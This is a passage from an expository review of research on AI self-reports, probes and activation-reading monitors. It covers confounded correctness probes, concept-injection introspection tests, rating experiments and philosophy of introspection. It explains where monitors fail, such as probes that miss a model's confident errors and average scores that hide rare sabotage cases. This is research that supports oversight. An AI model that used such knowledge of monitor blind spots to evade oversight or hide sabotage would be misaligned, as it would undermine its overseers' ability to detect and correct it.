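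The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether weaker clues in the descriptions could improve on predictions made from the conversation alone. On a subset of the claims, the clues alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the conversation alone. Adding the clues to the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

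The cause in these experiments was usually a feature of the prompt, so a strong reader could often find it in the text, unlike the hidden word in Taboo. The activations may still contain further information despite the tools' failure. Opus read the tools' output, whereas Oldfield and colleagues trained their adapters directly on labelled runs.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of edits. One version of each model learned from 23,944 claims about itself, and another learned from the same number of claims about the other model. For both targets, the other model's predictions were as good as the target's own. In Belinda Li and colleagues' hint task, however, Qwen3-8B had a 25-point advantage in predicting itself. Such advantages may be fragile. Alternatively, varied behaviour may require more training data, because both models have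 to learn how the target generally behaves before any private signal can help.

### Probes that follow the model's own judgement

Even when a target's activations do contain a private signal, the signal may follow the target's opinion of its answer instead of the truth. The two usually coincide, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn either. To separate them, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer mathematical and film questions eight times each. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, took one of each, and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. The study used only the pairs on which the model gave a confident verdict both times. This produced four groups:

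| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

In Lu's example of group C, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and gives that answer an 86% probability of being correct. A probe that tracks correctness should rank group B above group C, and one that tracks the model's judgement should rank them the other way round.

A simplified version of Lu's algebra shows how a probe can learn the wrong one. Suppose a right answer shifts the activation by a vector c and a wrong answer by −c, while endorsement shifts it by s and rejection by −s. The average of group A is then c + s and that of group D is −c − s, so a probe built from their difference has the direction 2(c + s). The difference between the averages of groups C and B is 2(s − c). The probe therefore scores C above B by

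2(c + s) · 2(s − c) = 4(|s|² − |c|²).

Whenever the model's judgement shifts the activations more than correctness does, the probe scores wrong answers that the model believes higher than right answers that it rejects. This happens even though the probe perfectly distinguishes right answers the model believes from wrong answers it rejects.

Lu tested a probe built by subtracting the average activation on all wrong answers from the average on all right ones, without using the model's verdicts. The activations came from the last token of each answer, before the model had to judge it. For each of the four models, Lu fitted the probe on mathematics and tested it on films, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank C above B, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874 for that reversed order.

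Lu also estimated separate directions for judgement and correctness. Across subjects, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441 for telling right from wrong in the conflicting cases, worse than chance. Within a single subject, it did better than chance in only one of eight tests.

The probe's score rises when the target is confident, so the probe misses the target's confident errors even though the two share no weights. Lu selected conflicting cases, so the results do not show how common such cases are in ordinary use. The study covers directions computed from averages, in models of up to 14 billion weights. A more flexible probe, or one trained on many conflicting cases, might find a better signal of correctness.

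The results don't directly explain the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found, because their probes read the question before the model had answered. But a signal of successful retrieval could have a similar weakness. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it answers correctly.

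### What a small average gain means for rare cases

The rare cases for which operators often install a monitor, such as sabotage or a confident and dangerous mistake, have little effect on its average score. The AUROC averages over all positive cases, so if a share ε of them is of the rare kind, then

AUROC = (1 − ε) · AUROC_common + ε · AUROC_rare.

If ε is 2%, a monitor that goes from guessing to perfect on the rare cases and doesn't change on the others gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 overall. The original run added about that much on the hint task. A slight improvement on common cases could produce the same gain without helping on the rare ones. A monitor can also score 0.95 overall while ranking every rare case below every negative case, if it scores 0.97 on the rest.

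A small average gain is therefore no reason either to dismiss access to the target's own computation or to rely on it, because its value depends on which cases the gain comes from. The experiments on disagreements suggest that the gain is larger when the text leaves the outcome open, which is encouraging. But those cases were not rare, making up more than a tenth of the test data, and nobody had selected them for being dangerous. Lu's experiment is a reason for caution, because a signal from inside the target can be most misleading when the target is confidently wrong.

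The experiments on prompt edits provide even less evidence about rare behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded any behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, because rarer behaviour is harder to measure reliably. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 responses, there is a 97% chance that a sample of 30 will contain no example. Developers also use activation-reading tools on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. In a post about their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They add that most published case studies do not compare the tool with a reader who has only the transcript.

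False alarms also matter more when harmful runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, operators will see about 100 false alarms for each harmful run. A better ranking helps them only if, at the threshold they use, it reduces false alarms or catches more harmful runs without adding false alarms.

Researchers can measure the benefit directly by collecting or constructing enough of the rare cases and scoring them separately, with the answer margin and a text-only reader as baselines. With 100 such cases, the standard error of a detection rate is at most five percentage points. That is too large to establish a one-point advantage, but small enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 80 of the cases from one that catches 50.

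## When a model reports its own state, is it observing it or inferring it from the input?

A self-report needs no labelled examples, so it could in principle cover rare cases for which nobody can train a probe. But a self-report can be correct without any access to the state it describes. If a model says that it is unsure who was mayor of a small town in 1911, the report may depend on a failed attempt to retrieve the name. Or it may depend only on the question, since anyone can guess that few texts mention the mayor. In the first case the model observes its state, and in the second it infers the state from the input. Both produce the same report here, so experimenters have to create cases in which observation and inference would produce different reports.

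### How concept injection works

Lindsey created such cases with concept injection, which changes a model's activations but not its prompt. To get a vector for a concept, he asked the model to tell him about a word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference roughly represents what is specific to that word.

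Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, he added nothing.

A reply counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. The order matters because injection tends to make a model write about the concept, and the model can then find the word in its own text. In one reply that failed, with a vector for amphitheatres injected in a late layer, the model denied any injection, called its state its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

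Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, at the best strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the Claude models in public use claimed an injection in 100 control trials, which puts the true false-alarm rate of each probably below 3%. For a yes-or-no report with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the AUROC is

(1 + H − F) / 2,

so 20% and 0% give 0.60. An operator could trust such a report when it came, but it would miss four injections in five.

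Lindsey also tested several simpler explanations. One was that an injected vector makes the model say "yes" to anything, but at the strength used, it did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Another was that the model claims an injection just to start talking about the concept. In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept after denying an injection, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

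Lindsey notes that most trials fail, that the results probably depend on the wording of the prompt, and that models never encounter injections in normal use. The experiment confirms only that the model detected an injection and named the concept. When a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", it may be making this up. The explanation in the prompt also matters a great deal. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

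The prompt never changes, so a successful report must depend on the activations, but it need not depend on a process that monitors them. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context. An odd prompt could trigger the same mechanism.

### A third condition that alters the prompt

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial, which left the activations alone and put statements such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" in the prompt. A model that can observe that someone has changed its activations should distinguish these trials from injections, while a model whose reports respond to anything unusual should confuse the two.

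At first, each model could choose between only two answers, an injected thought or no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much like Claude, raising few false alarms on control trials and detecting a substantial share of the injections. But both also reported injected thoughts on many of the trials with the altered prompt. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection on any trial, so it did not reproduce the original effect.

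The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a third answer. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Gemma preferred "no intervention". Qwen reported an intervention slightly more often than before, but also did not distinguish the two kinds. So only Llama and Gemma passed the original test and failed the harder one. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar but less clear pattern.

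This weakens the case that a "yes" in the original test reports a change to the activations themselves, though the experiment's design limits how far that conclusion goes. The altered prompts contain the manipulation in plain words, so a model could identify them by reading, without access to its activations. A model that gets these trials wrong is failing partly at reading or following instructions, so its errors are weaker evidence about introspection.

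The injections that the open models detected best were also made very early in the network, at layers 2 to 8. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best layer was the second of 80. A vector added there goes through almost all the processing that an ordinary word receives, so its effects may resemble those of a word in the prompt. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected injections best at a much deeper layer. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on that model because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

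Lindsey ran a related test on Claude. He injected a concept vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did well above chance at getting both right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, so the injected concept and the text remained separately available. But each question specified which of the two to retrieve. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the model had to determine whether a concept had come from the text or from an injection, which is harder and closer to what a monitor must do.

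A perfect score may be impossible in principle. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts probably produce activations very similar to those an injection produces. In those cases, no reader of the activations could tell the prompt from the injection, whether or not the reader was part of the model.

### When does a label require access to the activations?

Singh and colleagues state a general condition that such tests should meet. Let t be the text, h(t) the model's activations on it, and y the label that the model has to report. The mutual information I(a; b) measures in bits how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. A test of access to internal states needs

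I(t; y) low and I(h(t); y) high.

The label should be predictable from the activations but not from the text. Concept injection meets this condition. If a coin toss decides whether to inject a vector, the text carries no information about the outcome, while the activations can carry up to one bit.

Taken literally, the condition cannot hold in an ordinary run, where nobody changes the activations. Because the weights are fixed, the text determines the activations, which in turn determine the label, so the two quantities are equal. Singh and colleagues seem to mean information that depends on how the model processes the text and that an observer without the model could not recover. On this reading the condition is a matter of degree, because a more capable observer can recover more from the text. That makes it the same kind of comparison as fitting a probe to another model's activations.

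### Neurofeedback and the meaning of the labels

In neurofeedback, a screen shows people a live measure of their own brain activity. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models, and Singh and colleagues re-examined it. The original experiment uses short first-person descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Researchers fit a probe to the model's activations on these sentences and split the probe's scores into two groups. They show the model a list of sentences with their group labels and ask it to label a new one. Ji-An and colleagues took correct answers as evidence that the model can monitor its own activations.

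The labels come from the activations, but they also follow the meaning of the sentences, because the probe was fitted to separate wrong actions from acceptable ones. A model can infer from the examples that one label stands for wrongdoing and then judge the new sentence, as it would in any classification task.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels "wrong" and "acceptable" before fitting the probe. The probe's direction is then arbitrary, so its scores still come from the model's activations but no longer have an obvious meaning. The accuracy of both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

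Ji-An and colleagues had also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without labeled examples. For these directions, Singh and colleagues averaged the vectors that enter the first layer over each sentence and trained a probe on the averages. These vectors identify the words but contain none of the model's later processing. The probe predicted the labels about as well as the model did, and sometimes better.

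Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which asked whether models can report the relative strength of competing beliefs. For example, a prompt might present evidence that Rome is the capital of France, contradicting the model's knowledge that the capital is Paris. The researchers measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. For the strength of the original belief, Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time. A probe that received only the starting vectors for "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, was right 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that simple properties, such as how often a name occurs in text, may explain this.

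The results show that success in the original tasks does not require access to internal states. The failure after shuffling is weaker evidence that the models lack such access, because the new task is also harder to learn. An arbitrary direction in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and the model received at most 499 labelled sentences. Even a probe that received the activations directly might need more examples than that. To test whether the model lacked access or only data, one could train a probe on the activations for the same examples and compare its accuracy with the model's.

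### Masked introspection

If a model has difficulty learning what a label means, experimenters can simply ask it whether anything in its computation changed. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights this question, as part of a project with more than 78,000 measurements. While a model worked on an item from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered one part of its computation by zeroing, scaling, replacing or adding noise to activations. Unlike Lindsey's vectors, these changes did not represent a named concept.

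Ferrara compared the answers with those from three kinds of control. In sham runs, Ferrara changed nothing, so a model that always reports a change gains no advantage. In other runs, Ferrara added a random vector at the same place as the main intervention, to test whether a model responds to the particular change or to any disturbance. This vector was meant to disturb the output as much as the main intervention did, but the calibration achieved this for only one model. The last control was an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the text.

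Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. Whether the score was above or below chance depended on how Ferrara counted unreadable answers. Further tests on attention heads, on sparse autoencoder features and at layers from 8 to 31 gave no better results.

The activations did contain the missing information. At the altered layer, a linear probe identified the altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. When Ferrara fitted the probe to deeper layers, it made no errors on 48 held-out examples, so the signal was still there shortly before the models answered.

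Training made the models' reports match changes in their activations. Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random vectors that replaced the activations at the first three tokens. On 100 new vectors, the adapted model reported all 100 changes, and it raised no false alarms on 100 sham runs. Singh and colleagues describe a similar result by Rivera and Africa (2026), in which a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 95.5% of injections without false alarms.

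The comparison between the probe and the untrained model is uneven, because the probe learned what an altered run looks like from 144 labelled activation vectors, while the untrained model had no such examples. The adapter did have them, and its success shows that the architecture can carry this kind of information into a report, but not that the ability was there before training. Singh and colleagues excluded trained models from their study because training may install a new mechanism for one task. Ferrara's adapter, for example, may have learned what the activations at the first three tokens normally look like.

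### What a constant answer hides

The tight bound on the AUROC covers only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which produced all 11,216 pairs. The test across all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, with no more than 94 from any one model. In that test, Qwen answered "no change" on every readable trial, while Mistral reported a change on 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5, whatever information its activations contain.

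Psychologists handle this problem with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a person can distinguish two situations from how readily they say "yes". Suppose a model's internal evidence of an injection follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 in untouched runs and on 1 in injected ones. The model reports an injection when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Injections reported | False alarms | AUROC of the yes-or-no report |
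|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 2.33 | 9% | 1% | 0.54 |

The evidence is equally good in both rows, and an observer reading it directly would get an AUROC of 0.76. But a cautious threshold makes the report look almost uninformative.

Research on how models detect injections suggests that such thresholds matter. According to Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to a distributed circuit that responds to anomalies. Adding a single learned vector increased detection reports by about 75% on concepts not used to find that vector, while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. The vector apparently changed how readily the model reported an injection. Lindsey also found that Claude models Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised more false alarms in some cases, and that models without any chat training reported injections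 no more accurately than chance. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect how developers trained a model to talk about itself.

Ferrara found a similar signal in Qwen's stated confidence. Although Qwen always answered "no change", its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on altered ones. Confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.65. That AUROC was the largest of eight estimates, so chance may have inflated it. The alteration could also have disrupted the model in a way that would lower its confidence in any answer.

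The random-vector controls complicate the conclusion that untrained models cannot detect changes. GLM-4-9B reported a change on about 5% of sham runs and 7% of runs with the main intervention, but on 38% of runs with a random vector. A random vector also changes the computation, so "yes" was the correct answer in those runs. Using these answers to distinguish random-vector runs from sham runs gives an AUROC of about 0.67. Ferrara treats them as a response to general disturbance because they do not identify the intended target. They still seem to track whether anything changed, although each condition had fewer than 100 runs.

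### Ratings on a scale

A rating may preserve more information than a yes-or-no answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small chat models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with probes on the models' activations. To build each probe, they generated replies under two opposing instructions, such as to be sad or to be happy, and subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other. In this experiment, a state such as happiness therefore means a position along a direction in the activations.

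The models took part in 40 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After each turn, the researchers asked for a rating in a separate copy of the conversation, so no rating could influence a later one. They compared each rating with the probe's score on the model's last reply before the rating question.

When Llama-3.2-3B simply gave its most probable digit, it tended to repeat the same number throughout. The researchers therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits to compute an average rating:

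E = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 9 · P(9).

If the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 10%, the average is 7.1. If the probabilities shift to 60% and 40%, the average rises to 7.4, although the most probable digit is still 7.

The rank correlation between these averages and the probes' scores ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Probes with random directions showed no significant correlation. For three of the four states, the correlation was already present after the first turn, so it did not arise only because both measures drifted over the conversation. The correlation was stronger for some states in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe's score explained up to about 93% of the variation in the ratings.

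The correlations alone do not show that the model observes its state. A cheerful reply can raise both the probe's score, because the probe reads the activations on that reply, and the model's rating, because the model can read its own words. Comparing the probe with random directions does not rule this out, since we would not expect a random direction to follow the tone of the text. A better control would predict the ratings from the conversation alone, using a model that has no access to the target's activations.

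Martorell and Bianchi also added the probe's direction to the activations, and the ratings moved as predicted. This is evidence of a causal link between the activations and the ratings that does not depend on the wording of the conversation. But a vector that makes a model write more cheerfully should also raise the number it gives for happiness. Lindsey describes a similar case, in which a researcher stimulates a model's representation of love and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with the word that the stimulation favours. The answer is accurate and depends on the state, but the model could have given it without first representing that it was in that state.

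This difference may not matter to an operator, because a rating that reliably follows an internal direction is useful whether or not the model represents itself as happy. But the informative rating requires the probabilities the model assigns to the digits, which an ordinary user of a chat model does not see.

### Which states can a model put into words?

A model may detect a change it cannot describe. When Lindsey injected random vectors, Opus 4.1 reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials, even with vectors as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. At a suitable strength, concept vectors with reversed signs were about as effective as ordinary ones. For both random and reversed vectors, the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, so the model may have detected the injection correctly but invented the description.

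Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models generally detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is, and then guess common words such as "apple". "Apple" was also among the most frequent words in the false alarms of one Claude version that Lindsey tested. But guessing cannot fully explain Opus 4.1's successes, since a model that guessed common words would rarely name one of 50 randomly chosen concepts. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

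Lindsey points out that naming the concept is the less surprising part of a success, because the injected vector already pushes the model towards the word. Zeroing part of the computation supplies no such word, so Ferrara had no right answer for scoring whether models named the altered content in those runs. When Ferrara asked at which layer a change had occurred, the models said they could not tell in 967 of 1,184 cases.

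Models may report their states better when the prompt provides words for the possible answers. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the models that located injected vectors only had to choose among labels in the prompt, whereas a question about layers requires a model to connect its activations to numbers, and nothing in its text input links the two. So a model can report a state poorly because it lacks a connection between that state and a word, even when other parts of the network use the state.

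### Tracking without a dedicated monitor

A dedicated monitor would be a mechanism that represents the model's own states and is distinct from the processing that produces its ordinary answers. None of these experiments establishes one, but several establish tracking:

| Finding | Does the report follow the activations? | Could the text explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: injected concepts | Yes, on about a fifth of trials | No |
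| Ji-An and colleagues: original neurofeedback labels | Not established | Yes |
| Ferrara: main interventions, untrained models | No measurable link in the two models with most data | No |
| Ferrara: interventions at one site, trained model | Yes, almost perfectly | No |
| Martorell and Bianchi: ratings in ordinary conversations | Possibly | Possibly |
| Martorell and Bianchi: ratings with an added vector | Yes | No |

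The circuit that Macar and colleagues found comes closest to being a monitor, because it affects reports of injections and responds to the model's own activations. But according to Singh and colleagues, the study does not determine whether the circuit represents the model's states or merely reacts to unusual input. They argue that behaviour alone cannot settle this, because every task a language model performs, even judging the sentiment of a review, uses its activations.

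Lindsey's results also give little support for a single general monitor. Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network. But injections meant to make it accept a planted word as its own worked best only slightly past the middle, and had no effect at the deeper layer. Lindsey thinks the most ordinary explanation is several narrow circuits, some of which may have developed for other purposes.

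A mechanism that responds to anomalies could still help an operator who suspects that someone has tampered with a model's activations. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, because the activations that follow are normal for that prompt and there may be no anomaly to detect. A model's success at reporting injections is therefore little reason to expect it to report accurately on hints.

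## Must a self-report come from a process separate from the state it reports?

Experiments have not established that language models contain a dedicated monitor, but a self-report may not need one. Philosophers have long disagreed about the same question in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know their own minds in a special way, but they disagree about what makes it special. Some think that a separate process detects the mental state and can get it wrong. Others think that the report and the state are too closely connected for certain errors to occur. Even if this connection prevents some misreports of a state, it may not reveal when the state itself is wrong.

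### Introspection as detection

The classic case for a separate process comes from Armstrong (1968), in *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*. He treats introspection as an inner counterpart of perception. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To introspect is to acquire a belief, true or false, about one's current mental state.
2. When the belief is accurate, the state has caused it.
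3. Nothing causes itself, so the belief and the state are distinct.
4. Distinct things can occur without each other.
5. A person can therefore have the belief without the state, or the state without the belief.

In Armstrong's example, a frightened person believes they are angry. The fear causes the belief, but the belief misdescribes the fear, much as a bush can make someone believe they see a bear. If mental states are brain states, introspection is the brain scanning itself. Another scanner could check the first, but a finite brain can't keep adding scanners, so at least one must go unchecked.

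Armstrong also says that to show they are aware of their anger, people would have to recognize angry behaviour in themselves and others, and do something to encourage or restrain it, such as putting their heads in cold water. Pressing a button that turns on a red light whenever they are angry would show only that they can sort their states into two groups. When Ferrara's trained model reports an alteration, it does something like turning on the red light. To meet Armstrong's standard, it would also have to use the information, for instance by giving less weight to an answer it produced while altered.

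That two things are distinct may not imply that they can occur without each other. A brick wall, for example, is distinct from its bricks but can't exist without them. *Introspection and Distinctness* also calls the meaning of "distinct" in this debate notoriously hard to pin down. In a transformer, an activation and the later token that reports it are different events, so every self-report is distinct from its object in the weakest sense. A useful monitor needs a stronger kind of distinctness, because its report has to stay accurate when the mechanism behind the state goes wrong. Armstrong's argument shows at most that a state and the report of it can occur without each other, not how often they do.

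### Scanning oneself and scanning others

Sydney Shoemaker, one of Armstrong's main critics, argued in 1963 that introspection differs from perception. I can see a tree and see that Jones hasn't noticed it, but I can't perceive one of my own mental states and also perceive that I am unaware of it. Armstrong replies that a divided mind makes this possible. After bad news, one part of a person may notice that another part has not accepted it. Neural networks offer a more literal example of such a division. When Zou and colleagues suppressed the gate heads, the model reported that nothing had changed even when its router heads still held the location of the injected vector.

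Another objection, which Armstrong attributes to Wittgenstein, is that observing a mental state changes it. Armstrong accepts that close scrutiny often does this, but thinks ordinary awareness usually doesn't. He regards this as a practical difficulty, as it is when a measuring instrument changes what it measures.

If introspection is scanning, people's scanners point at their own minds only by chance. Armstrong accepts that someone could in principle be directly aware of another person's mental states. *Armstrong et al. on inner sense* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out two arguments against him based on this. Crispin Wright argues that the theory is false because inner sense would make telepathy possible, and telepathy is not possible. Richard Moran and Dorit Bar-On argue instead that self-knowledge is unlike telepathy applied to oneself. In Bar-On's example, a brain scanner registers hunger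 in a person who sincerely denies being hungry and acts as if they aren't. She thinks we would doubt the scanner before we doubted the person.

Neither argument carries over easily to language models. An activation oracle reads another model's activations, which comes close to the telepathy that Wright rules out. Models also lack the authority that Bar-On describes. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen denied every alteration, but the record of the interventions supported the probe on its activations. So a model's self-report needs independent support, though this doesn't refute Bar-On's view of people.

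### Could a rational creature be blind to its own beliefs?

Shoemaker's later and more influential objection concerns *self-blindness*. A self-blind creature is rational, has ordinary beliefs and understands what a belief is, but has no first-person access to its own beliefs. It can learn about them only from its behaviour, as other people would. If introspection were a kind of perception, such a creature should be possible, just as a rational person can be blind.

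Shoemaker argues that a rational person could not be self-blind, meaning able to learn about her own beliefs only in the way other people can. Suppose a self-blind woman believes that it is raining. Because she is rational, she can see that asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" would be absurd. If asked whether she believes it is raining, she can work out that the right answer is "yes". She would speak and act like someone who knows her own beliefs, so there would be no reason to say that she doesn't. On Shoemaker's view, when a rational person with the necessary concepts believes something, having that belief partly constitutes believing that they have it. Other philosophers reverse the relation and hold that when people take themselves to believe something, this can make it true that they do.

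Amy Kind replied in 2003 that this does not rule out an inner sense, because even if every rational creature can know its own beliefs, it might do so with a scanner. Self-knowledge is also imperfect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate trusts her mother but wrongly believes that she doesn't, because her therapist told her so. A defender of the constitutive view could answer that Kate is relying on testimony or is not fully rational at that moment.

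That defence limits how useful the view is to an operator. If self-reports have authority only while a system is rational, they are least reliable when its reasoning has failed, which is when the operator most needs a monitor. Shoemaker's argument from behaviour is also weaker for language models, because a model trained on human writing could avoid absurd statements about its beliefs by imitating people, even if it lacks the rationality that his argument assumes.

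### Thoughts that make themselves true

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) gives the clearest case in which a self-report's dependence on the state it reports guarantees its truth. Suppose someone thinks, "I am now thinking that water is wet." To think this, they have to think that water is wet, so the thought is true whenever anyone has it. The self-description is distinct from the thought it describes but contains it, so there is no detector between them that could fail.

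The guarantee covers only what the person is thinking at that moment, not what they thought a minute ago, why they thought it, or whether the thought is true. "I am now thinking that the hint did not affect me" is true even if the hint did affect the speaker. Similarly, a model that writes "I am now writing about aquariums" makes the sentence true by writing it, but a reader learns nothing from it about the rest of the computation.

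Wright objects that applying a concept requires the possibility of applying it wrongly, so a judgement that cannot be false may not be a real achievement. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge* adds that it is hard to explain how a method guaranteed to produce true beliefs could be substantial enough to provide knowledge. One reply is that only the match between the two thoughts is guaranteed. The thinker still needs the concepts of water and wetness, and can misapply them elsewhere.

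Burge's account also helps with a puzzle that Paul Boghossian raised in 1989. Many attitudes depend partly on their relations to other things. Wanting lemonade, for example, includes being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it. Boghossian argued that inner observation could not reveal such relations, and that knowledge based on inference or on nothing would not be privileged. Burge denies that people must identify these relations to know their own thoughts. In his cases, the self-description takes over the content of the thought it contains, along with whatever relations give the thought that content.

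This does not help when the question is about the relation itself, as when an operator asks whether a hint changed an answer. A report could contain a perfect copy of the model's current thought without showing whether the hint changed the answer.

### Answering by looking at the world

On other accounts, people often learn what they believe without looking inward at all. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that someone who is asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the same facts as someone who is asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule of inference:

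p; therefore, I believe that p.

Whenever someone follows the rule, the conclusion is true, because a person who reasons from a premise believes that premise. This holds even if the premise is false or the person has no good reason to accept it. The rule still looks like a mistake, because any given person doesn't believe, or has never heard of, most facts. The rule also explains why people can't learn what others believe in this way, since the fact that it is snowing doesn't show that a neighbour believes it.

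Matthew Boyle objects that the inference will not seem reasonable to the person making it, because snow is not evidence about anyone's beliefs. Others point out that the method works less well for desires, intentions and beliefs held with some doubt. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise a difficulty that matters more for monitoring. Thinking about a question can produce a new belief instead of revealing the person's existing one. Defenders can answer that the person at least knows the new belief, but an operator usually wants to know the old one.

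A language model could answer questions about itself in a similar way. In Lu's example, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and accepts the result. If it is then asked whether it believes the product is 197, it could repeat the calculation, get the same result and answer "yes". The answer would correctly describe the model's judgement but would not correct the error. A hint poses the same problem because it stays in the conversation and can influence the second answer as it did the first.

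Jordi Fernández proposes a *bypass model*, in which the evidence that makes a person believe something also directly causes their belief that they believe it. Seeing snow, for example, produces both "it is snowing" and "I believe that it is snowing". The two normally agree because they have a common cause. But if someone changed only the first belief, the second would stay the same. Such a report would track the evidence instead of the state it describes. Concept injection can reveal this failure because it changes a model's internal state without changing the text.

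### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

Peter Carruthers thinks people understand themselves with the same "mindreading" system they use to understand others, so he too rejects a special inner detector. He argues that this system evolved for social life and was only later used for self-knowledge. It takes in sensory information, including the words people hear in their heads, and interprets it using background knowledge and the situation. In his view, people can know their beliefs and desires only through such interpretation, though they can know their sensations without it.

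Krista Lawlor gives an example of such interpretation. Katherine stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". These words alone don't show whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming. She might imagine holding a newborn, notice that this makes her happy, and conclude that she wants one. Her inner speech and feelings give her evidence that an observer lacks, but she still has to interpret it.

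A study by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) supports the idea that people interpret themselves, often wrongly. People chose between identical products, and the position of the products influenced their choices. When asked for their reasons, they cited quality. As in the hint test, the explanation left out something that changed the choice. Wilson later accepted that the study concerned unconscious causes, and that people do have privileged access to the causes they are conscious of.

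Moran objects that people who had to interpret themselves would be alienated from their own attitudes. For an operator, it matters more that interpretation gives the target little advantage over another reader. A model's hidden written reasoning may resemble inner speech, but a separate model could read and interpret it too. That second model would be separate from the state it reports, but it may still make the same mistakes as the target if both have learned the same misleading ideas about why models act as they do.

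### How light can a definition of introspection be?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan extend this debate to language models. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it requires neither immediate access nor a separate detector. A model can meet it by reasoning about its own text as it would about anyone else's.

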